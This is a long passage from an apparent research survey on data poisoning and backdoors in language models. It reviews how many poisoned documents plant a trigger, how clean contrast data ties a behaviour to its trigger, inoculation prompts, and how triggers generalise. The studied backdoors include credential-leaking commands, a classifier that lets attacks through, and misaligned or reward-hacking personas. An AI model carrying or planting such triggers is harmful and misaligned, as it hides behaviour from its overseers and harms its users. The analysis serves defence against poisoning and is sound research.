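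Researchers studying poisoned pretraining data had mostly assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Souly and colleagues tested whether an attack's success depends on that share.

### Seventy-two pretraining runs

The study covered 72 models trained from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Models of each size were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is roughly the best ratio for a fixed amount of computation (known as Chinchilla-optimal). The two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double that amount of text, making eight combinations of model size and data. Each combination was tested with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data, with three runs for each number.

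The behaviour, writing gibberish after the trigger, was simpler than the German switch. Souly and colleagues sampled continuations of 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared their *perplexity*, which is e raised to the average loss per token. Text with a perplexity of 50 is as hard to predict as a series of choices among 50 equally likely tokens. They counted the backdoor as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was visibly degraded from about that point.

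No model learned the behaviour from 100 poisoned documents, but models of every size learned it from 250, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

These results rule out the idea that triggered documents must make up a fixed share of a model's training text. At the standard ratio of training text to parameters, the largest model trained on about 22 times as much text as the 600-million-parameter model, but it needed no more than 250 triggered documents. If the smaller model needs between 100 and 250, a fixed share would require between 2,200 and 5,400 for the larger one.

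The experiments don't show that the number of poisoned documents needed is exactly constant across model sizes. With only three counts tested, the requirement could rise from just over 100 documents for the smallest model to just under 250 for the largest, and the final results would look the same. The timing narrows this range somewhat, because models of every size developed the backdoor after seeing a similar number of poisoned documents. In the runs with 500 poisoned documents, the results for all sizes overlapped throughout training.

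### Packing poisoned examples into batches

Full pretraining runs cost too much to repeat for every variation, so Souly and colleagues also resumed training of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from a checkpoint halfway through its pretraining. Using the German switch, they varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5% over 300 steps, or roughly 300 to 15,000 examples. The ASR depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. A model at 5% reached a given number of poisoned examples 50 times sooner than a model at 0.1%, with far less clean text in between, but had about the same ASR at that point.

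The amount of clean text a model had already seen also made little difference. They took checkpoints from about a quarter of the way, halfway and almost all the way through pretraining, and trained them at the same learning rate on batches containing only poisoned examples. All three had a high ASR after four batches. This fits Chang and colleagues' finding that later checkpoints gained no more from an exposure to an invented fact than earlier ones.

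The four batches held 1,024 sequences each, so the models had seen about 4,100 poisoned examples, far more than the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment. Part of the reason seems to be how densely the poisoned examples were packed into batches. When Souly and colleagues poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of a batch, the denser batches required more poisoned examples to reach the same ASR. For a given density, it made little difference whether a poisoned batch came at every step, every second step or every fifth.

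They hypothesize that the model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, but they did not test this separately. A batch with 512 poisoned examples produces only one such step, while 512 batches with one poisoned example each produce 512.

The influence rule from the previous section does not predict this effect, because to a first approximation an example adds the same amount to the update whether or not it shares a batch with other poisoned examples. That approximation holds only for small steps, and it likely fails here for two reasons, though both are inferences. First, common optimisers rescale the gradient, so a gradient 500 times larger does not move the parameters 500 times as far. Second, the gradients for all the examples in a batch are computed before the step, whereas examples in separate batches can each correct the error that remains after the previous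 step.

In an ordinary pretraining run, 250 documents scattered over thousands of steps nearly always land in different batches. The number of poisoned documents is then almost the same as the number of steps that include one, so we cannot tell from the 72 runs which number has to reach a threshold.

### Fine-tuning with more clean data

Fine-tuning takes less compute than pretraining, so researchers can keep the model fixed and vary the amount of clean data widely. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate (ASR). Using a formula fitted to their results, they estimated that reaching an ASR of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about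 34 in a dataset of 100,000.

Such formulas give only rough estimates. The one for GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model fine-tuned to switch to German, gives 32 and 37 triggered examples for the same two dataset sizes, while the runs needed between 50 and 90. But like the formula, the runs showed no large effect of dataset size.

The clean data in the Llama experiment was not a very demanding test, however. Each poisoned example came with one clean example in which the model refuses a harmful request that has no trigger. The additional clean data consisted of harmless questions and answers, which do little to discourage the model from complying when it sees the trigger.

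In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) used clean data that opposes the behaviour more directly. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent to add a command that leaks the user's credentials when the system prompt gives the year as 2026. The clean examples were the same kind of conversation with an earlier year and no extra command. Across 161 runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as learned if the ASR was at least 90%, with one output per prompt.

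No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples learned the triggered behaviour, even when these made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples. Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that learning depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

The floor at 750 is good evidence that a high share is not enough, but the evidence that the share has no effect is weaker. The backdoor took hold in none of 18 runs with a share below 15%, 22 of 48 at 25–35%, 6 of 17 at 35–45% and all 4 above 65%, which is a clear rise with one dip. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so runs with many poisoned examples mostly also had a high share, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Every run also lasted two epochs, so runs with more clean data had more gradient steps, which may have hidden some of the effect of dilution.

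Chance mattered a great deal near the threshold. Four runs with the same 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples ended with almost the same training loss but attack success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. The number of poisoned examples needed is therefore better described as a range over which a backdoor becomes likely than as an exact minimum.

### The number depends on the behaviour and the training

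The experiments so far give quite different numbers.

| Behaviour and model | Clean data | Poisoned examples needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gibberish, pretraining, 600M to 13B parameters | 6 to 260 billion tokens | more than 100, at most 250 |
| German, continued pretraining of Pythia 6.9B | none in the poisoned batches | about 4,100, in 4 steps |
| German, fine-tuning of GPT-3.5-turbo | up to 100,000 examples | 50 to 90 |
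| Extra command, fine-tuning of a 4B agent | 795 to 3,181 examples | 750 to about 1,000, each used twice |

The rows use different definitions of success, so the table shows only that "250 documents" is a result for one behaviour under one set of conditions.

The learning rate alone can change the number of poisoned examples needed severalfold. When Souly and colleagues lowered it by a factor of 16 for GPT-3.5-turbo, the number needed for an attack success rate of 80% rose from 20 to 90. It would have risen to 320 if each example's effect were proportional to the learning rate and the effects added up. Llama also needed more examples at lower learning rates.

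The order of the data also matters. At the start of fine-tuning, 20 poisoned examples were enough to give Llama the backdoor, but at the end, after thousands of clean examples, 20 failed and about 100 worked. Fewer were enough when less clean data came first. Clean data did not make the backdoor harder to learn when it was mixed with the poisoned examples, and Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation. The result also conflicts with the Pythia checkpoints, where the amount of earlier clean text made no difference. One possible reason is that narrow fine-tuning data changes a model's behaviour in a way that more of the same varied web text does not.

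For more complex behaviours, 250 documents may be far too few. Hu and colleagues used that many to train a harmful-command backdoor into five models with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. After post-training, none of the five issued the command, even with 32 samples per prompt. With 50,000 documents and a trigger made of rare characters, the best-of-32 attack success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. These three models were each trained on a different amount of text.

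If only the number of documents mattered, those three figures should be similar. But each comes from a single run, and three runs of the largest model with a higher dose ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%, so the differences could easily be noise. The figures were also measured after post-training, so a model could have learned the behaviour from 250 documents and then lost it.

### What forgetting predicts

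The results on invented facts suggest that the spacing of poisoned documents matters. Gains fade with further training, and the same 250 documents are further apart in a longer run, so more of each gain should be lost by the end.

We can put rough numbers on this. Suppose that every exposure raises the log probability of the triggered behaviour by one unit, that each gain fades separately, and that the share left after t steps follows the line that Chang and colleagues measured for identical passages in a 7-billion-parameter model:

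r(t) = 0.25 log₁₀(25,000 / t), and zero after 25,000 steps

Suppose also that each step uses 4.19 million tokens, as in their experiment. The model's gain at the end of training is then the sum of r(t) over all the poisoned documents, where t is the number of steps since each document appeared. The table compares this sum with what Souly and colleagues observed.

| Run | Poisoned documents | Steps between them | Gain left at the end | Observed |
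| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600M parameters, 12 billion tokens | 100 | 29 | 34 units | no backdoor |
| 600M parameters, 12 billion tokens | 250 | 11 | 86 units | backdoor |
| 13B parameters, 260 billion tokens | 250 | 248 | 11 units | backdoor |

The last two rows have the same number of triggered documents, but with forgetting, the long run ends up with an eighth of the short run's gain. It would need about 2,000 triggered documents to match the short run.

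By the same calculation, the total should depend mainly on the number of exposures in a run much shorter than 25,000 steps, because most of them still count at the end. In a much longer run, early exposures have faded completely, so the total should depend only on how closely spaced the recent ones are, which is their share of the data.

The prediction doesn't match the observations. The mismatch can't be explained by assuming that 11 units are enough and that more makes no visible difference, because 100 documents in the short run, with 34 units, did not work.

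Most of the other experiments were too short to test forgetting well. The Pythia runs lasted 300 steps, over which the formula predicts less than a twofold difference between the lowest and highest shares. Llama's longest run, at 32 examples per batch, took about 3,100 steps.

### Possible explanations

Larger models may learn more from each exposure, as Chang and colleagues found for invented facts. For this to explain the table's results, the 13-billion-parameter model would have to learn at least three times as much from each document as the 600-million-parameter one, which is possible.

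The 2-billion-parameter models were trained on between 20 and 80 billion tokens, so their runs can be compared with model size held fixed. At the forgetting rate measured in the 1-billion-parameter model, 100 documents should leave about 17 units in the shortest run, and 250 should leave about 13 in the longest. Yet 100 documents failed and 250 succeeded. Model size can't explain that, but the gap between 17 and 13 is small, and it disappears with the forgetting rate from the 7-billion-parameter model. The comparison therefore only hints that something else is involved.

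Triggered behaviours may also fade more slowly than facts, because poisoned documents all teach one simple rule in varied contexts, while a passage about an invented government contains many details. If the calculation uses the slower rate of forgetting for paraphrased passages, the gap between the short and long runs falls from a factor of eight to between four and five. A rule as simple as "after this phrase, write gibberish" might last even longer than those passages.

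Both explanations are inferences from experiments on different models and different kinds of text. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would mean planting the same documents in models of one size, training some for far fewer than 25,000 steps and others for far more, and tracking the log probability of the behaviour after the trigger.

### Specific texts become diluted

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) came closer to this design in *Hubble*, but used ordinary texts instead of triggers. They pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens and inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data. They chose at random how many times each text appeared, from 0 to 256, so differences in memorization come from repetition and not from some texts being easier to memorize.

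On nearly every test, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized a text less well when the same number of copies was spread over 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. The extra clean data diluted what the model learned, as the forgetting calculation predicts for runs of this length. A text with 256 copies appeared about once every 390 million tokens in the smaller dataset and once every 2 billion in the larger. The 250 documents in the 13-billion-parameter backdoor run were about a billion tokens apart, which is within that range, so spacing alone can't explain why the memorization study found dilution and the backdoor study did not.

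The timing of the copies also mattered. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only during the first quarter of training, the final 1-billion-parameter model did not retain them. The model memorized more when all the copies came in the last quarter than when they were spread evenly through training.

The two studies also measured different things. Wei and colleagues often used sensitive measures, such as the loss on a text, which can detect partial learning. The backdoor study counted a rise in perplexity above 50 as a success. A backdoor that raised perplexity by 200 would still count as a success if it became moderately weaker, so some dilution could have gone unnoticed.

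Some evidence suggests that varied texts teach more durable associations. Wei and colleagues trained another 8-billion-parameter model on paraphrases of the biographies instead of exact copies. With many repetitions, it was better at giving personal details when prompted with only the person's name.

Models don't always need hundreds of exposures to learn specific facts, either. After training on 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens could supply a missing detail almost every time if the prompt contained the rest of the biography. It did much worse when the prompt contained only the name. The number of copies needed depends on how demanding the test is, as it does for triggered behaviours.

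### A threshold in preference data

Preference training gives the best-known result that seems to show that the share of poisoned examples matters more than their number. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) planted a trigger in the data used to train a reward model, a program that learns from human preferences to score a chatbot's responses. They then used those scores to train the chatbot by reinforcement learning. The backdoor did not carry over to the chatbot when less than about 5% of the preference data was poisoned.

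This 5% share is much higher than in any of the successful pretraining runs, but it does not show that the share matters rather than the number of poisoned examples, because 5% of a fixed-size dataset is also a fixed number. Souly and colleagues point out that this study and others on post-training did not examine how success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data. Separating the two explanations would require adding clean preference data while keeping the poisoned examples the same.

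The backdoor may have needed so many examples because it was trained indirectly. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on the triggered behaviour itself. Here, the reward model first has to learn to score harmful responses highly after the trigger, and the chatbot then has to produce such responses during reinforcement learning and be rewarded for them. A weakness at either stage would stop the backdoor. This explanation is also an inference, and it would apply whether the threshold depends on the number of examples or on their share of the data.

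### Model size

Several results suggest that larger models need fewer examples when trained on the same data. Bowen and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning in LLMs*, concluded that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized texts after fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter model. Hu and colleagues gave three models the same amount of text and the same share of poisoned documents, with file paths containing a company's name as the trigger. After post-training, the best-of-32 attack success rate was 13% at 0.6 billion parameters, 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. Individual runs at 1.7 billion ranged from 24% to 84%, but the overall increase with size is large. This may be partly because the behaviour survives post-training better in larger models, rather than because they learn it faster.

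If larger models learn faster, the 13-billion-parameter model should have needed fewer documents than the 600-million-parameter one. It needed a similar number, which suggests that the additional clean text increased the number needed, roughly cancelling the effect of model size. Souly and colleagues consider this possible. If so, the number would stay nearly constant only while data grows in proportion to model size, at about 20 tokens per parameter.

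Developers now often train on far more text than that. Liu and colleagues describe a 16-billion-parameter model trained on about 440 tokens per parameter. In that run, 250 documents would be 1,680 steps apart. By the forgetting calculation, only the last 14 would still count at the end, and their combined gain would be less than 1.5 units, compared with 11 in the longest backdoor run. If only the number of documents matters, 250 would still be enough. Nobody has yet published a backdoor experiment at 440 tokens per parameter, so the result for 13-billion-parameter models can't show which prediction is right.

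## How a behaviour becomes tied to its trigger

A model can learn to write German without learning when to do it. Suppose that a developer fine-tunes a chatbot on 1,000 cooking questions that all begin with the same trigger phrase and all have German answers. The model could fit these examples equally well by writing German after the phrase, whenever the subject is food, or all the time.

Tests on new prompts can then have three outcomes. With *gating*, the model writes German only when the phrase is present. With *leaking*, it also writes German without the phrase. If it has learned nothing, it writes English either way. Pretraining favours gating because ordinary English text counteracts leaking. A fine-tuning dataset may contain no such text, so fine-tuning experiments can show what happens without it.

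### Clean examples can create a backdoor

In the number-list experiment, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. When they trained it only on 5,000 poisoned lists, which the German-answering copy had written for Michael, it never answered in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael.

The researchers then added 100,000 clean examples, lists the original model had written for users with other names or no name. The new model answered in German for 72.0% of prompts mentioning Michael and 0% of control prompts. These percentages count every sample, with five drawn for each of ten everyday questions. The researchers call this *homeopathic learning*, after the homeopathic belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

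Adding clean data also added training steps, but a model trained on the 5,000 poisoned examples alone for as many steps as the largest mixture still gave no German answers. With 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the rate of German answers was at most 4.0%, and they were about as common for names that never appeared in training as for names that did. Removing the names from all examples brought the rate to 0% in each of nine settings. A single pass over 50,000 poisoned and 1,000,000 clean examples produced a rate of 84.0%, so repetition wasn't necessary.

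With the training set fixed at 30,000 examples, the rate was 0% when all the data was clean, rose to 58.7% when 30% was poisoned, and fell back to 0% when all of it was poisoned. A second set of runs peaked at 46.0% with 35% poisoned, so the height and position of the peak are approximate.

Number lists are an unusual kind of poisoned training data, because this hidden transfer works only between models that start from the same parameters. But Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in three settings that don't depend on hidden transfer.

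| Poisoned examples | Behaviour measured | Trigger present, no clean data | Trigger present, clean data added | Trigger absent, clean data added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number lists | German answers | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| Archaic bird names | 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% | at most 6.1% |
| Reward-hacking answers | misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Patched digits | classified as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | at most 0.3% |

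In the bird experiment, each poisoned example paired a request for a bird species on behalf of Michael with a name that has gone out of use since 1838. The clean examples used other people's names and current bird names. After training on 600 poisoned and 20,000 clean examples, the model answered unrelated questions from Michael as if it were the 19th century. The judge model's figure of 71.9% for how often this happened is probably too high, because its grading was lenient. A researcher hand-checked 220 answers from another model that the judge had marked positive, and only 55.5% showed a coherent persona. The rest often contained archaic fragments, but these too appeared only for Michael.

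The reward-hacking examples, in which the assistant games the stated scoring rule, came with an *inoculation prompt*. This is a system prompt in which developers openly ask for the unwanted behaviour during training, so that the model will connect the behaviour with the request and behave normally once they remove the prompt. Here the prompt became a trigger for worse behaviour than the data contained, including advice to commit crimes. The increase from 6.7% to 15.7% is much smaller than in the other settings, and the untrained model was already at 4.3%. All runs took the same number of steps, so extra training did not cause the increase.

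The image classifier is the clearest example of what happens without clean data. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The training set also contained correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The trained network called 83.5% of the digits 0 to 4 a seven even without the patch, but the patch rarely made it call a 5, 6, 8 or 9 a seven. It had tied the behaviour to the kind of digit rather than to the patch. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits 0 to 4 without the patch stopped this, and the patch then made the network call digits that were never poisoned a seven.

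Something similar may have happened in the number-list model. If training tied German to the task of continuing number lists, an ordinary chat question would not trigger the German.

### The clean examples have to provide a contrast

If this explanation is right, clean examples should work only when they include the task without the behaviour. In the number-list experiment, replacing all the clean lists with general instructions and answers reduced the German rate to 0%. Replacing half of them reduced it from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who wrote the answers. General instruction data also failed in the bird experiment. The most effective clean examples there gave modern names for the same birds that had archaic names in the poisoned data.

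Clean examples do not always have to match the poisoned ones closely to have an effect. In the reward-hacking experiment, the rate was 6.7% with poisoned examples alone. Adding clean answers to the same kind of task raised it to 15.7%, and adding a common set of general instructions raised it to 9.7%. Adding mathematics problems had no visible effect (6.0%).

The following account is inferred from how gradient steps add up, as nobody has followed these gradients through training. An early poisoned example makes German more likely both for number lists in general and for the name Michael. If the model represents the task much more strongly than the name, most of the change is to the link between the task and German. Without clean data, that link soon becomes strong enough to fit the poisoned examples, which leaves little error from which to learn about Michael. Each clean list, however, partly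 reverses the change to that link. The next poisoned example then has a large error again, and its gradient further strengthens the link between Michael and German, which the clean lists don't affect.

### A regression model

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple mathematical version of the explanation. It uses ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of features to data while penalising large weights. The penalty keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original. There are only two features, the task and the trigger, and the formula gives the share of the behaviour that ends up on the trigger:

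L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

- L is the expected share of the source model's behaviour that the fine-tuned model shows on a chat prompt containing the trigger.
- n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples.
- q measures how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same prompts without the trigger).
- a and c are the penalties for putting the behaviour on the task and on the trigger. Both are in units of examples, so a = 50 has the same effect as 50 extra examples that contain the task without the behaviour.

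The penalty a is much smaller than c because the task is a much stronger feature than a name, so a small weight on the task is enough to produce the behaviour.

To see where the formula comes from, set the full behaviour to 1, and let b_task and b_trig be the parts that the fit puts on the task and on the trigger. Leaving out random noise, the fit minimises

n_p (1 − b_task − b_trig)² + (a + q n_c) b_task² + c b_trig²

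The first term is the error on the poisoned examples. The second combines the penalty on the task part with the error on the clean examples, where any behaviour tied to the task is a mistake. The third is the penalty on the trigger part. At the minimum, (a + q n_c) b_task = c b_trig, so the larger part goes to whichever feature has the smaller coefficient. Solving for b_trig gives L.

The table uses the constants that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, with n_p = 5,000 and q = 1.

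| Clean examples | Cost of using the task | Cost of using the trigger | Part on the task | Part on the trigger (L) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 1,500 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 5,050 | 1,500 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 100,050 | 1,500 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

Without clean data, L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. With 100,000 clean examples, L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 0.76. Unlimited clean data would raise it only to 0.77, because 5,000 poisoned examples do not fully overcome the penalty on the trigger. The model's only assumption about the percentage of German answers is that it rises with L, so L is not the percentage itself.

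The formula reproduces the rise as clean data grows, the failure of unrelated data (q = 0), and the peak at an intermediate share when the total is fixed. It also suggests why homeopathic learning is compatible with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents needed in pretraining is nearly constant. Going from 100,000 clean examples to a million changes L by less than 0.01, and a pretraining set has plenty of contrast from the start.

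Measurements inside two of the number-list models agree with the explanation. Clarke and colleagues found that instructing the original model to answer in German shifted its internal activity at one layer by 736 units. Training only on poisoned lists shifted activity in the same direction by 100 units for prompts mentioning Michael and 51 for control prompts, too little to produce German. Training on the mixture shifted it by 600 units for prompts mentioning Michael and only about 30 for control prompts.

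### What the formula does not explain

According to the formula, poisoned examples alone cannot raise L above a/(a + c), about 0.03 here, however many there are. But Gemma-3-4b-it, an open model with 4 billion parameters, averaged 76% German answers for Michael and none on control prompts after training on 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean data. So clean data is not always necessary, even for gating.

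When the number lists came from a misaligned model, 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean examples led to misaligned answers on 70% of prompts mentioning Michael, but 150,000 of each led to misaligned answers on only 26%. This contradicts the formula's prediction that more examples of both kinds should always help.

The formula predicts that too few poisoned examples will fail regardless of the clean data, but not how sharply the success rate changes with their number. With 100,000 clean lists, the German rate at the best point in training averaged 0% for 400 poisoned examples, 21.3% for 500 and 78.0% for 1,500. L rises only from 0.21 to 0.25 between 400 and 500 examples. Either the behaviour appears abruptly once L passes some level, or something outside the formula sets the minimum number of poisoned examples.

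Batch size may affect whether a model learns a triggered behaviour. With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples, none of the nine runs with batches of 16, 32 or 64 produced German, but some runs with batches of 128 and all three with batches of 256 did. In these runs, learning began at roughly one poisoned example per batch. This is not a general rule, since runs with 1,500 poisoned examples still learned the behaviour with about half a poisoned example per batch, and the 250 documents in the pretraining runs were spread far more thinly.

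The choice of optimiser had an even larger effect. In the Gemma runs, plain gradient descent never produced German answers at any of three learning rates. AdamW, a common optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter, produced them at rates of 88% to 98% on the same data. In the bird experiment, plain gradient descent did teach the persona, but the persona leaked, appearing at rates of 8.8% for Michael and 10.1% on control prompts. Rescaling may matter because it enlarges the steps for parameters with small gradients, which could include those that respond to a single name. Clarke and colleagues did not test this, and they note that the runs without rescaling may have had too little training.

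### When the poisoned examples work alone

In other experiments, the poisoned examples alone teach the behaviour, and clean data only confines it to the trigger. Dubiński and colleagues describe an experiment in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 90 questions with answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as favourite composer. All the questions included the same unusual formatting instruction. Training on these examples alone produced a Hitler persona with or without the formatting. When the researchers added 3,000 benign examples, the persona appeared only with the formatting.

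Another experiment by Clarke and colleagues shows that a trigger can preserve a behaviour that ordinary training data would otherwise suppress. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, and 19% to 25% of its answers to general questions became misaligned. Adding 30,000 ordinary instructions and answers reduced this to between 3.4% and 6.4%, about the same as for the original model. They then added a distinctive system prompt to the risky examples and trained on the same mixture. Misalignment stayed low without the prompt but reached 49% to 54% with it. A meaningless deployment tag also worked in runs with 6,000 risky examples, so the effect did not require a prompt that, like this one, described the assistant as evil.

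General instruction data was enough for the risky advice but not for the number lists. A likely reason is that the risky advice had spread to general questions, so ordinary answers contradicted it directly. The German behaviour seems to have attached to number lists, so only other number lists could contradict it. Contrast examples are useful when they come from the contexts where the behaviour would otherwise appear.

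Some of the unplanted triggers that Dubiński and colleagues found arose in the same way. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained poisonous ingredients. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard test questions. But when they changed the question "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" to be about a fishing trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned. In another experiment, they mixed insecure computer code with ordinary chat data. Even when 90% of the mix was insecure code, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, compared with 25.0% when the system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. So a small share of ordinary data can make a model look safe on ordinary prompts. Training on the benign data after the bad data, instead of mixing them, can also leave such triggers.

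### The same example can have different effects

The same 5,000 number lists had no measurable effect in one training set and created a backdoor in another. The same 90 questions caused leaking in one and gating in the other. An example's effect therefore depends on the rest of the training data, which limits any filter that scores examples one by one. Training a test model on only a suspicious subset is also an unreliable check, because it leaves out the clean data that might make the subset effective.

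The risk can arise without an attacker. Developers sometimes train one model on outputs from several specialised models. Clarke and colleagues suggest that if one of the specialised models has an unwanted trait, its subject area could become the trigger for that trait in the new model, with the other models' outputs serving as the contrast.

No one knows how often homeopathic learning happens in practice. The language-model experiments used two small models and purpose-built data. Nearly all the experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. When Clarke and colleagues trained all of Gemma's parameters, all nine runs learned the German backdoor, but six later lost it completely. They did not test pretraining, where a model always sees the poisoned examples alongside a great deal of clean text.

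### Clean answers with the trigger present

A clean example can also contain the trigger without showing the behaviour. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) tested where to put clean answers in six setups, using models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Most training answers came with an inoculation prompt and combined a wanted trait, such as writing in French, with an unwanted one, such as writing in capitals. A clean subset showed only the wanted trait.

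Pairing clean answers with varied prompts that did not ask for the unwanted trait reduced leaking. Pairing them with the inoculation prompt had little effect on leaking but weakened the triggered behaviour roughly in proportion, so replacing half of the unwanted answers under that prompt removed about half of the behaviour. Leaving unwanted answers under ordinary prompts increased leaking substantially.

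Leaking was also higher on average when all clean answers had the same standard prompt than when their prompts varied. In the setup where the unwanted trait was a poetic style, leaking with one standard prompt was even higher than when every example had the inoculation prompt. A model trained with a single clean prompt could learn that this prompt switches the behaviour off, rather than the intended lesson that the inoculation prompt switches it on.

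A fixed prompt can become at least a partial trigger for everything a model learns under it, even when every training example has that prompt and there is no clean data. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 risky-advice examples under an inoculation prompt, with a low learning rate. The model then gave misaligned answers 11.3% of the time without the prompt and 53.4% of the time with it. Training with the prompt and fifteen paraphrases of it raised the rate without the prompt to 24.2%. Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, report a similar trade-off across seven setups. Rephrasing the prompt during training could restore wanted traits when the prompt was absent, but it also brought back unwanted ones.

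Leaking may also be visible in the model's internal activity. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trained a new word as the label for unwanted behaviour. Without the label, models leaked more when training had shifted their internal activity further in a direction associated with recklessness. The rank correlation between this shift and leaking was positive in all six combinations of model and task, ranging from 0.49 to 0.94. Each correlation compared only six training methods, so the weaker correlations could easily be due to chance.

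### How exact the trigger becomes

Even when a behaviour depends on a trigger phrase, we may not know which part of the phrase sets it off. The phrase's features always occur together, so the problem of attributing the behaviour to one feature arises again within the phrase.

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) studied this in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that labels prompts as attacks or as benign. The trigger, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", cites a numbered internet standards document (an RFC) and made the model label an attack as benign. The table shows the share of attacks labelled as benign by models trained on different numbers of poisoned examples, with one output per prompt.

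| Text placed before the attack | 15 poisoned | 20 poisoned | 25 poisoned | 50 poisoned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The exact trigger | 25% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| A different RFC and section | 16% | 26% | 92% | 96% |
| An RFC with no section | 11% | 20% | 81% | 90% |
| Another authority with a section | 8% | 4% | 20% | 17% |
| A section with no authority | 4% | 0% | 3% | 5% |

With 50 poisoned examples, near-trigger accuracy was 4% for other RFC citations and 83% for citations of other authorities. The model had learned to treat "RFC" as the trigger, rather than the full phrase or technical citations in general. No clean example was built to pair an RFC citation with the correct label, so nothing in the clean data contradicted this association.

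Lelle suggests that the model first memorizes something close to the exact string and later settles on the simpler feature. The table is weak evidence for this, since each column is a separate model and not a later stage of the same one. Because the label is either-or, the pattern could also appear without any change in what the model has learned. If every RFC citation pushes the model towards "benign" and the exact trigger pushes slightly harder, the exact trigger will cross the threshold first, and the other citations will follow as training strengthens all their effects. Log probabilities at successive checkpoints could distinguish the two explanations.

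The feature that triggers the behaviour also varies between models and trigger phrases. Llama 3.2 1B, trained with the same phrase, responded to almost any prefix beginning with a lowercase "per". When Lelle used a longer trigger made of common words, the first model learned to respond to a combination of several words and became sensitive to capital letters.

When the trigger is a written instruction, an even wider range of prompts can set off the behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the Hitler training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Afterwards, the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought out the persona in anywhere from 0% to 90% of answers, depending on the training run. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could also bring it out. With a different inoculation prompt, only very similar wording brought out the persona.

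Even when the trigger is an invented word, other prompts can set off the behaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a made-up quarantine token to confine bad behaviour. After fine-tuning on risky advice, misalignment also rose when the system prompt put the assistant in "quarantine", "sandbox" or "simulation" mode. None of these prompts had any effect before the fine-tuning. Negating the original prompt often failed to stop the behaviour, so the model had learned to respond more to the token than to the sentence's meaning.

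Contrasting examples can make the trigger more specific, in the same way that they produce gating. Dymkiewicz and colleagues added a password to the inoculation prompt and included clean answers with wrong passwords in the training data. They then tested nine wrong passwords and three altered versions of the right one, and all produced much less of the unwanted behaviour than the right one did. Similarly, half of the clean examples in Clarke and colleagues' number-list data contained names other than Michael, which ruled out "any name" as the trigger. The model stayed in English even for names it had never seen in training. The study did not test names that resemble Michael.

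A model's existing associations with a trigger can also help tie a behaviour to it. Clarke and colleagues trained one model on five names, each paired with its own language. When the names suited the languages, such as Pierre for French and Dmitri for Russian, each name triggered only its own language. With five common American names, the model learned only German and French.

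## Whether triggered examples are learned before or after ordinary ones

Training computes the loss on each example, so a developer can look at these losses without knowing the trigger. If the loss on poisoned examples falls sooner or later than the loss on clean ones, sorting the data by loss at the right point in training would gather the poisoned examples at one end of the list, though studies disagree about which end.

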